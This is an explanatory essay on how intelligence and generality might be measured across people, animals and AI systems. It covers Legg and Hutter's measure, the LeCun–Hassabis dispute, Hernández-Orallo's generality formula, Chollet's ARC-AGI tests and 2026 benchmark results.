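Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate an agent's score, because no program can calculate K for every string. If one could, someone could use it to write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose K exceeds a million bits. That program would need perhaps a few thousand bits, but by definition no program shorter than a million bits can print that string, which is a contradiction.

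To find the shortest program for a string, one would have to run all the shorter candidates, but some programs never stop, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are just slow. One can therefore find a short program without ever being sure that it is the shortest.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) sampled environments to avoid calculating K. They generated the environments as random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Random generation produces short programs more often than long ones, in the proportions that the weights require, so an agent's average reward over the sample estimates its score. They stopped any program that took more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each environment twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

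They tested most of their agents on 10,000 sampled programs each. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that only tracked each action's average reward, then several versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning. A simplified, runnable relative of AIXI scored highest. In shorter runs, the AIXI relative lost its lead because its more complex model of the world took longer to learn. The order of the others stayed the same, and small changes to the programming language made no real difference.

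This is encouraging, but all the agents were fairly simple learning programs and all the languages were variants of BF. Legg and Veness point out that a list-based language such as Lisp would give more weight to environments with list-like structure, and a logic-based one such as Prolog would favour logical rules. They suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each challenge is about as likely in the test as in life. That would make the test more useful, but someone would have to decide whose life it should resemble, since a bat and a human face different challenges.

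An older test, the C-test, is more like an IQ test. Its questions are letter sequences such as a, d, g, j. Its designers replaced K with a measure that can be calculated because it also counts how long a program takes to run. Legg and Hutter report that people's results were reasonable and that people found more complex sequences harder. They object that the C-test only tests whether people can spot patterns, whereas an agent in the world also has to act and explore.

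### No free lunch

Some critics hold that David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 "no free lunch" theorem rules out any universal measure of this kind. The theorem applies to methods that search for the best solution to a problem. Any two such methods do equally well on average if the average gives equal weight to every possible problem, so a method that beats another on some problems loses by just as much on the rest.

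A small prediction problem shows why. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences. Whatever the first three digits are, one sequence continues with 0 and another with 1, so every rule for guessing is right for exactly 8 of the 16, however much computing power it uses. Guessing 1 after 0, 1, 0 continues the alternating pattern, but among all possible sequences it is right no more often than guessing 0.

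Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to their measure, because they do not weight all environments equally. The reply is sound, and it also applies to the actual world. Fewer than one in a thousand binary sequences of a given length can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the sequence. Almost all problems drawn uniformly from the possible ones are therefore noise, with nothing to learn. But the actual world has regularities, such as unsupported objects falling and winter following autumn, so a learner that expects regularities does better than one that expects none.

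But if the world is not a uniform draw, then which learner is best depends on the distribution it is drawn from, and 2^(−K) on some particular machine is only one proposal for that distribution. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one operated by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of roads. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving, but it is the better driver on Earth because it already has so much knowledge of Earth built in.

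### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

People also start with much built-in knowledge and with senses suited to one planet. In December 2025, a public quarrel began over whether this means that human intelligence is not general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on The Information Bottleneck podcast's *EP20* (2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes an earlier talk in Paris in which he gave the same reason for disliking the term AGI.

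His main example was chess. People are bad at it, he said, because they lack the memory to explore the tree of possible moves. He also mentioned Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago, while robots still cannot do what any cat can do.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. In his view, a system is general if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it amazing that people could invent chess at all,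 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, sided with Hassabis.

Hassabis is right that universal intelligence and the ability to learn anything are different ideas. Legg and Hutter measure universal intelligence by how much reward an agent actually collects across all computable environments. Being able to learn any one of those environments, with unlimited resources, is much less demanding. A commenter in an online discussion, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, made this distinction by saying that humans can learn "anything not everything".

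However, the Turing machine argument shows very little about people. With unlimited time and memory, BF, a programming language with eight symbols, can also compute anything computable, and so can the processor in a cheap phone. Being able to run any program is also different from being able to learn any task, since someone has to supply the program. If people are general only in the sense that they can run any program, then so is almost every computer since the 1940s, and nobody thinks those computers have human-like intelligence.

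### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun set out his side more fully with three co-authors in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution shaped people for tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people can adapt impressively within that range but not far outside it. They accept that an educated adult can do many things, and that people can specialise in anything from plumbing to mathematics. But they think it is circular to define generality by what humans can do and then treat humans as the model of it.

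They give the example of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, they write, because ordinary computers now play far better and writing a program that beats him is not difficult. People overestimate his ability because they compare him with other people.

The chess example supports their argument less than they suggest. "Good at chess" is always a comparison, and today's chess programs might also look poor against perfect play. More importantly, Carlsen's losses to computers concern capability, which is how difficult a task a system can do, whereas the dispute is about generality, which is how evenly it succeeds across different kinds of task. A person who is mediocre at chess, cooking, carpentry and French is more general than a chess program, though worse at chess. The argument also fits poorly with the fact that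 people learned chess, which played no part in their evolution, well enough to beat every computer until the 1990s. People also wrote the programs that beat Carlsen, even if those programs are easy to write.

A better example is echolocation, which the paper mentions in passing. Most people can hardly do it at all, though bats do it very well. There is also some experimental evidence that people do badly in unfamiliar environments. Legg and Veness describe a test by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues in which people and a simple Q-learning program moved around small artificial worlds in search of rewards, and the people did no better than the program. Legg and Veness suspect that the worlds had random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but their explanation supports LeCun, since it implies that people depend on the kinds of pattern they are used to.

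Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis that even if brains were roughly equivalent to Turing machines, which they doubt, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

Humans can indeed represent only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Consider rules that take a number of yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer. Three inputs have 8 combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. With 100 inputs, writing down an arbitrary rule takes a table of about 10³⁰ entries, more than all the computers in the world could store. But every finite system has this limit, including a crow, an LLM and any future machine, so the argument can't show that people are more specialised than anything else. And nearly all the missing rules are patternless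 tables that nobody would want to learn, for the same reason that most binary sequences are noise.

Almost any computer is general by Hassabis's standard, which assumes unlimited resources, while nothing is general if the standard is handling all possible problems under real limits. Neither standard helps to compare a person with a crow or an LLM, because that comparison depends on how many useful things each can learn with the resources it has.

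Goldfeder and colleagues propose that AI researchers give up AGI as a goal and aim instead for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to useful tasks outside the human domain. They would measure progress by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They note that their definition is close to one by the AI researcher François Chollet, who also emphasises learning over existing skill, but they reject his use of humans as the benchmark.

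The paper is less fair to Legg and Hutter. It calls their definition infeasible because no finite system can perform strongly in all computable environments. But Legg and Hutter proposed a measure, not a goal, and an agent can score higher or lower on it without reaching the maximum. Speed is a useful measure for cars even though no car can reach the speed of light. The paper also says that Legg and Hutter emphasise ability over adaptability, but their agents have to discover what earns a reward in each environment, and Legg and Hutter point out that the measure reflects how quickly an agent learns from experience.

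Goldfeder and colleagues also use the no-free-lunch theorem to support an argument about energy. They say that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. This may be true, but it is a different claim from the theorem, which holds however much energy a system has. The argument also assumes that tasks have little in common, but a child who learns to read can use the same skill for recipes, contracts and books about chess. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure and hurt when they compete for the same capacity.

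### How much of the dispute is about words

SAI would have to be able to learn everything humans can do and more, which most people would call general. Another commenter in the *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* discussion similarly argued that machines would meet most people's definition of AGI if they surpassed humans in all domains where humans are intelligent, as LeCun predicts they eventually will. The paper's answer is that the name a field gives its ultimate goal matters, because a goal modelled on humans leads researchers to imitate humans. That is a reasonable concern about research priorities, but it isn't evidence of how general people are.

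The meaning of AGI is also changing as AI systems improve. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. He now thinks they cannot yet learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with better definitions. SAI depends on which tasks have utility, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave utility undefined, mentioning economic value and social agreement as possibilities. They regard the choice as a side issue, but it is central to a measure of intelligence because it affects how much each task counts, as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's measure. If utility means economic value, a system that learns tax law quickly may rank above one that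 learns birdsong quickly, and another definition could reverse the order.

Speed also has to be defined. The agent that soon settled for 0.9 per round adapted faster than the one that kept exploring until it reached 1, but it did worse in the end. One also has to decide whether to measure speed in hours, examples or electricity, and whether to give a system credit for starting quickly if it already knew something similar.

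The main factual question is whether one system can match the specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues think the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry, and they cite AlphaFold, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins, as evidence of what specialisation can achieve. AlphaFold's success shows that a specialist can do extremely well, but not that a broader system with the same resources would have failed. Testing this would require training both with equal resources and comparing them on the same proteins. The result might well differ for another pair of tasks, depending on how much the two have in common.

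## What a calculator's skill at arithmetic shows

AlphaFold is one of many programs that do a single thing far better than people. A pocket calculator is a much simpler example, and people often mention it to show that beating humans does not make a machine intelligent. The argument runs:

1. A calculator beats every human at arithmetic.
2. A calculator is not intelligent.
3. So beating every human at one task is not enough for intelligence.

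This argument is valid, meaning that if both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. If beating everyone at one task is enough for intelligence, then everything that does so is intelligent, and one exception refutes that. The first premise holds only for sums that fit the calculator's display, where nobody matches it. A patient child with a pencil can add two thirty-digit numbers exactly, but a calculator with a ten-digit display can't.

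Most people now accept the second premise, but it was not always obvious. Legg and Hutter note that people once regarded memory and calculation as hallmarks of human intelligence, and that both turned out to be trivial for machines.

Skill at arithmetic is not necessary for intelligence either. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) imagines a company that unveils a human-level AI. A visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. The makers reply that most people would fail too. (The product is 289,421.)

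### What does not follow

This conclusion concerns only one task, so success at many tasks might still be enough for intelligence. Similarly, someone who has cooked a thousand different good dinners might count as a good cook, though one good dinner wouldn't be enough. The claim that no range of performance is enough needs a separate argument, such as Block's example of a machine that converses by looking up its replies.

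A calculator's skill at arithmetic also doesn't show that intelligence is impossible to measure. Arithmetic is a bad intelligence test for calculators, but it may still be a reasonable one for people, because people who are good at it tend to do well on other mental tests too. The Wechsler test includes arithmetic for this reason. A calculator's score doesn't indicate what else it can do.

A third mistake is to conclude that an LLM is only a large calculator, and therefore can't be intelligent, because it produces each word through billions of multiplications and additions. This is a fallacy of composition, which assumes that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. Some people can speak French even though none of their neurons can. Legg and Hutter's definition avoids the mistake by placing no limits on how an agent works inside. Pointing out the fallacy doesn't show that LLMs are intelligent.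 To judge that, one has to look at what the whole system does or how it is organised.

### Whether a calculator has a little intelligence

Someone who thinks intelligence comes in degrees may reject the second premise and say that a calculator has a very small amount of intelligence. The argument still works with a small change. A calculator is far less intelligent than a person but better at arithmetic, so being better at one task is not enough to make a system more intelligent. This version matters more for a common scale because it concerns how to rank two systems rather than where to put zero.

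Whether a calculator has a little intelligence or none depends on the definition. Gignac and Szodorai's definition requires success at novel goals. A calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, but it does so by a procedure its designers supplied, so on a strict reading it scores zero. On Legg and Hutter's measure, it would score slightly above zero if its fixed responses happened to earn a reward in any environment, though so would a thermostat.

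### Deep Blue, a nutcracker and a thousand programs

Deep Blue is a harder case than the calculator, because chess seemed to require thought. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. Suppose bishops could also move one square sideways. Kasparov could no longer rely on the openings he had memorised, but he could learn the new rule from one sentence and still use much of what he knew about attacking a king. Deep Blue's engineers had built the old rules into its chips. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) treats this as typical of narrow AI systems, which people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure after a small change in context.

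Later game programs are less rigid. AlphaZero, a 2018 program from DeepMind, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) still counts it as narrow, because it needed more than five million practice games and did not carry what it learned from one game to another. But it copes with new rules better than Deep Blue, provided someone gives it the rules and time to practise.

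Clark's nutcracker, a North American bird of the crow family, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later. Hardly any person could do this without notes. By the calculator argument, this memory alone doesn't make the nutcracker more intelligent than people, or even intelligent at all. But unlike a calculator, the bird also has to find food it didn't hide, avoid hawks and raise chicks. The argument doesn't establish how intelligent the bird is. To find out, researchers would have to test it on other tasks, such as learning a new way to open a box.

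Suppose a computer had a thousand narrow programs, each better than any human at its own task. The original argument would not apply to it, because it would perform well across a wide range of tasks. Whether it is intelligent depends partly on who picks the program. If the user does, some of the intelligence on display is the user's. If the computer does, it still has trouble with tasks that need several programs at once, such as turning a French recipe for four into an English shopping list for seven. A thousand programs form 999,000 ordered pairs, and nobody will write instructions for each. A system that could work out for itself how to combine its programs would be much harder to dismiss as a collection of separate skills.

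*A short note on estimating intelligence from user profiles* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) describes a similar problem with game bots that replay chunks of recorded human behaviour. Because intelligent people produced the chunks, a statistical analysis of such a bot's activity could rate the bot as intelligent, though Hernández-Orallo thinks it clearly isn't. He also notes that researchers expect intelligence to correlate with success at a variety of games rather than at one. But the bundle suggests that variety is not enough if the makers already had the list from which the tester draws all the tasks.

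### Separating capability from generality

The calculator and Deep Blue are very capable at one kind of task but have almost no generality. A common way to record this is to rate performance and breadth separately, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) do in their levels of AGI in *Position*. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), they rate the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", where "virtuoso" means at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults. An adapted version of their table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists calculator software as narrow and not AI.

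The original scheme classifies a system as either narrow or general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this and propose five levels, based on how many tasks a system masters and how diverse those tasks are. Hernández-Orallo and four colleagues had already gone further in 2021, publishing a formula in *Scientific Reports* that expresses generality as a number.

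An agent's capability, written Ψ, is the area under a curve that plots the share of tasks it solves at each level of difficulty. If an agent solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none harder, the area is 5, so capability has the same units as difficulty.

Generality depends on where the successes lie. Let H be the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves. If it solves everything up to Ψ and nothing beyond, H is exactly half of Ψ. Any failure on easy tasks that it makes up for on harder ones pushes H higher. The formula turns this excess into a "spread":

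S = √(Ψ × (2H − Ψ))

Generality is 1/S, so an agent with a smaller spread is more general. Here are three agents on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10, with the same number of tasks at each level.

| What the agent solves | Average score | Capability (Ψ) | H | Spread (S) | Generality (1/S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 50% | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Half the tasks at every level | 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
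| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All three agents have the same average and the same capability, but the first is much easier to predict than the second. The first is certain to solve a task of difficulty 3, while the second has a 50% chance. The third is stranger because it fails at every easy task. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues also use a normalised version of generality that runs from −1 to 1, on which these agents score 1, 0 and −1.

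A calculator's score depends on which tasks the tester includes. If arithmetic makes up one task in fifty at every level, the calculator's curve is flat at 2 per cent, its capability is 0.2 and its normalised generality is 0. On a test of arithmetic alone, it would be extremely capable and general. The formula also doesn't account for why an agent fails. A specialist that masters half of all kinds of task has the same flat curve as an agent that gets a random half of every kind wrong.

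Unlike IQ, the measure doesn't need a reference group, as long as difficulty is based on a property of the tasks themselves, such as the number of smells an animal has to remember. If the tester defines hard tasks as those that most agents fail, the result again depends on which agents took part. Since each agent gets two numbers, one for capability and one for generality, there may be no single ranking. An agent with capability 7 and a ragged curve can't be ranked against one with capability 5 and a clean drop unless someone decides how much weight to give generality.

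### What the measure found in people, animals and programs

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues applied the formula mostly to existing data. In one test, 48 people and 12 programs continued letter sequences from the C-test, and the researchers used the C-test's measure of complexity as each sequence's difficulty. People's normalised generality averaged 0.45. Two programs built around regular steps through the alphabet reached high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some difficult sequences of the kind they were built for and missed easier ones of other kinds.

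In another test, people, macaques and six neural networks identified objects in distorted pictures. People were both the most capable and the most general. On the least distorted pictures, people and macaques always scored above 0.6, and none of the networks did so consistently. Generality and capability were strongly correlated (0.92), but the researchers warn that the narrow range of difficulty may have produced this correlation.

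Ten rats had to tell new smells from ones they had met before, with up to 72 smells in a session. Most of the rats had nearly flat curves, meaning that the number of smells to remember hardly predicted whether they would succeed. They did not simply do well until their memory was full and then fail. People could be uneven too. Of 496 people who traced routes through 23 mazes, about 13 per cent had a generality below zero, perhaps because they followed a strategy that suited only certain mazes.

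The researchers conclude that people tend to be more general than other animals and the AI systems of the time, except in the small artificial worlds where people had done no better than a Q-learning program. There, the machines were more general. Most of the tests also use a single kind of task, so they are a narrow basis for the conclusion. A person can perform very evenly across mazes and still be very bad at languages. The researchers described the LLMs of the day as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks, which would make them general without being very capable. That description is out of date, now that AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics.

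### Measuring generality and dropping intelligence

If capability and generality describe a system well, there may be no need to call it intelligent. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend evaluating LLMs this way. They compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that many people treat as an intelligence test, with rankings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores were not always the ones users preferred, and they did not reliably do better at practical tasks such as extracting names from a text.

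Dhar and colleagues think that people who test for intelligence rely on up to three assumptions. These are that a system should do well at many tasks (generality), that a fixed set of tasks can represent them (stability), and that a real inner property explains success (realism). Dhar and colleagues want to keep only generality. To show that it doesn't depend on the other two, they imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot on all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are the sports that matter, and the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports make incompatible demands and no such quantity serves them all.

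The example shows that one can aim for breadth without believing in an inner property. It doesn't show that there is no such property, because Dhar and colleagues stipulate that the sports are incompatible. If balance and quick reactions helped in all three, the realist engineer might do very well. For this case, Dhar and colleagues have a better argument, which is that different tasks often make overlapping demands, and that this overlap could explain why success at one goes with success at another even if there is no single thing called intelligence. They accept that intelligence may exist, but think evaluators gain nothing by assuming it.

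But their mathematics needs correcting. They first define generality as average performance across all tasks, which would give all three agents in the table the same score. They then rightly say that an average is not enough, and adopt a formula they attribute to the 2021 study. But their version measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own midpoint, rather than from the easy end. The agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and the one that solves only tasks above 5 therefore both get a generality of 0.31. An agent that solves every task up to 10 gets 0.11, while one that solves only those between 9 and 10 gets 3.5. On this formula, Deep Blue might well count as more general than a person. The 2021 formula doesn't have this fault, so the proposal could use it instead.

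Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on more tasks gives a more reliable average. If the tasks are drawn independently, the error shrinks by about the square root of their number, so a hundred tasks give roughly ten times the precision of one. But someone still has to choose the collection the tasks come from, and a handball club and a polo club would choose differently. Dropping the word "intelligence" removes an argument about what lies behind performance, but it leaves the choice of tasks as open as it was in Legg and Hutter's measure.

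### When people and machines find different things hard

A success-against-difficulty curve also requires agreement about which tasks are hard. Even among programs, the ranking can depend on how difficulty is defined. The 2021 study compared 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species. A neural network was the most capable when flowers were rated difficult because their closest lookalikes belonged to other species. A simpler linear method came first when the difficult flowers were those that took a long series of yes-or-no questions to identify.

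The disagreement may be much greater between people and machines if Moravec's paradox, which LeCun cited against human generality, is right. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. He argued that seeing and moving feel easy because evolution has had a billion years to perfect them, while abstract thought is recent. He called people "prodigious olympians" at perception and wrote that reasoning seems difficult only because they have not yet mastered it.

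Ordering tasks by their difficulty for people or for the machine could reverse the results of the 2021 formula. Suppose a test has two tasks, folding a shirt and multiplying two ten-digit numbers in the head. A person can do only the first, and a machine can do only the second. If the tester orders the tasks by how hard people find them, the person solves the easy one and counts as fully general, while the machine gets the lowest possible score. If the tester uses the machine's order, their scores swap.

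One reply is to rank tasks by the resources they require instead of using either order. This worked well for the letter sequences, where the length and running time of programs predicted what people found hard. But if Moravec is right, this ranking may not favour people in general. Folding a shirt takes a great deal of computation and multiplication takes very little, so people would be the ones who succeed at difficult tasks and fail at easy ones. This result would fit Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people are specialists.

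The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects Moravec's paradox. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has ever tested it and that it reflects which problems AI researchers find interesting. They ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. If forty out of a hundred tasks are easy for both and forty are hard for both, someone who looks only at the other twenty will think that tasks that are easy for people are always hard for machines, and vice versa.

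Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary story. He suggests that reasoning may depend on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill, and notes that early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess. Computer vision, he adds, was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until performance improved sharply around 2012. What is hard for a machine can therefore change within a few years. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) gives one possible explanation for the paradox, which is that machines do best where data is abundant. If so, how hard a task is for a machine depends partly on what people happen to have recorded.

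Recent tests partly support each side. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) gave five AI models long tasks on a computer. Of the tasks that would take a person more than two hours, 76.3 per cent were hard for the models, compared with 44.4 per cent of those that would take less than half an hour. Difficulty for people and for models therefore rose together, whereas a simple reversal would predict the opposite. But only 11.1 per cent of the short tasks were easy for the models, apparently because of what the models had to see and click on.

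The mismatch is clearer in *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tested 23 LLMs on small tasks that economists use in experiments. The models averaged 100 per cent on addition but did less well at counting the zeros in a picture, which demands less thought from a person. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026), which tested models on managing computer networks, capable models almost always solved one of the tasks labelled hard, while the weaker model Llama 3.1 scored only 10 and 33 per cent on two labelled easy.

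Narayanan's reply therefore removes the claim that difficulty is reversed between people and machines, but that isn't enough to establish a common scale. If eighty tasks in a hundred have the same order of difficulty for both, their measured generality still depends on whose order the tester uses for the other twenty, and on how many tasks like those twenty the test includes.

*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that a system can be intelligent without any intuition about the physical world. A tester who agreed could avoid many of the worst mismatches by leaving out shirts and footballs and keeping only mental tasks, though the mismatch between adding numbers and counting zeros would remain. This would also exclude much of what crows and octopuses do well. A shared order of difficulty is easier to find within one kind of task, since longer multiplications are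 harder for people and also take a computer more steps. But multiplying two five-digit numbers is still harder than folding a shirt for a person and easier for a computer.

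## Skill compared with the ability to learn new skills

A score on a set of tasks doesn't show how the system acquired its skill. Suppose two people get 90 per cent in a Spanish exam, but one started learning six weeks ago and the other grew up in Madrid. Only the first person's score is much evidence of an ability to learn.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) bases a theory of intelligence on the difference between skill and the ability to learn new skills. He argued that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. ARC Prize, a foundation that Chollet co-founded, describes this in *ARC-AGI* as a way to "buy" skill. Deep Blue's skill at chess came from built-in rules and AlphaZero's from practice, so neither program's skill shows how well it would handle a task its developers had not prepared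 it for.

### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew at the start, what it experienced and how far it had to generalise. He formalises this using Kolmogorov complexity, the shortest-program length that Legg and Hutter also used. For each task, he considers the solution, meaning the shortest program that reaches a required level of skill.

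- Scope is the set of tasks that count. A system can be efficient over a narrow scope and hopeless over a broad one.
- Priors (P) are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. If the solution takes 1,000 bits to write from scratch but only 800 with the untrained system's help, P is 0.2.
- Experience (E) is the relevant new information that the system meets in training, also as a share of the solution. Irrelevant data adds nothing. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again each time it comes up, so E can exceed 1.
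- Generalization difficulty (GD) is the share of the solution that the training examples leave open. It is 0 if the shortest program that handles the examples also handles the test, and close to 1 if that program is hardly any help.

For one task and one course of training, the score is GD / (P + E). The full formula averages this over the scope:

I = Avg over T [ ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ p(C) × GD(T, C) / (P(T) + E(T, C)) ]

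Here T is a task, θ is the level of skill required and ω is the weight the tester gives the task. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of C.

Suppose two programs learn a card game until both win 60 per cent of their matches. Both start with prior knowledge (P) of 0.2, and the generalization difficulty (GD) is 0.5. The first learns everything relevant from its first fifty matches, so its experience (E) is 0.8. The second misses most of what the same fifty matches contain and has to go over them repeatedly, so its E is 3.8.

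| | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 1 = 0.5 |
| Second program | 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 |

The two are equally skilled, but the first is four times as efficient.

A designer could also write the missing 0.8 into a third program by hand. Then P is 1 and E is 0, and for the same GD the score is again 0.5. The third program matches the good learner's score, although it has learned nothing. Chollet's theory therefore also needs tasks that the developers did not anticipate.

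Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the formula depends on a complexity that nobody can calculate and on a scope and weights that the tester chooses. It is also doubtful that intelligence is only efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, accepts such learning as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that such a broad notion reduces to it. A person with severe amnesia may reason well about a problem in front of them and remember nothing of it the next day, and whether they are a good learner depends on whether learning has to last.

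### The three ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to hold the terms of the formula steady instead of calculating them. The tasks rely only on "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist and that some of them pursue goals, so that all test-takers start with similar priors. Each task has its own rule and very few examples, which limits experience and makes generalising hard. If this works, a higher score reflects more efficient learning.

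In ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, the solver sees a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and has to apply the same change to a new grid. In one public task, the rule is to fill in closed shapes, so black cells enclosed by green lines turn yellow.

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format of the first test, but its tasks combine several rules or give symbols a meaning. For example, a task might have a key at the top in which a shape with one hole is red and a shape with two holes is blue. The solver has to recognise this as a key, count the holes in the grey shapes below and colour them to match. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives average human solving times of about 30 seconds per task for the first test and 300 seconds for the second.

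ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. A player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions or stated goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out by trial and error that it is a maze, what the guards do and how to win. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI system by comparing the number of actions it takes to complete each level with a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25 per cent. If it takes 100, it gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, with each level weighted by its number, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores (1+2+3)/(1+2+3+4+5), or 40 per cent, for that game.

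A total score is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because it doesn't distinguish learning every game a little slowly from failing to learn many of them. A system that finished every level using about 26 per cent more actions than the baseline would score 63 per cent, and so would one that played 63 per cent of the games perfectly and made no progress in the rest.

### How quickly the scores rose

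The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute-force search. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's model o3 scored 3.0 per cent in May 2025, and the best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra scored 95.0 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

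ARC-AGI-3 went the same way within six months of its release.

| When | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | ARC Prize's official test |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | ARC Prize's official test |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | OpenAI's own run, with two extra settings |
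| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | ARC Prize's Standard harness |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness |

Some of this skill may come from task-specific training. The foundation believes that developers trained their models, deliberately or not, on large numbers of tasks like those in the first two tests. While working on one such task, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in the grid, though nothing in its instructions gave the colours or mentioned ARC-AGI. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, repeating this millions of times. The model is then familiar with the kind of task, even though each test task is new to it.

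Similar doubts apply to Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder compares its ARC-AGI-3 result with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. The foundation tried to prevent such shortcuts by making the private ARC-AGI-3 games quite different from the public ones. Practice on the public games alone is therefore unlikely to explain Astra's result, but broader practice at discovering the rules of grid games could still have contributed.

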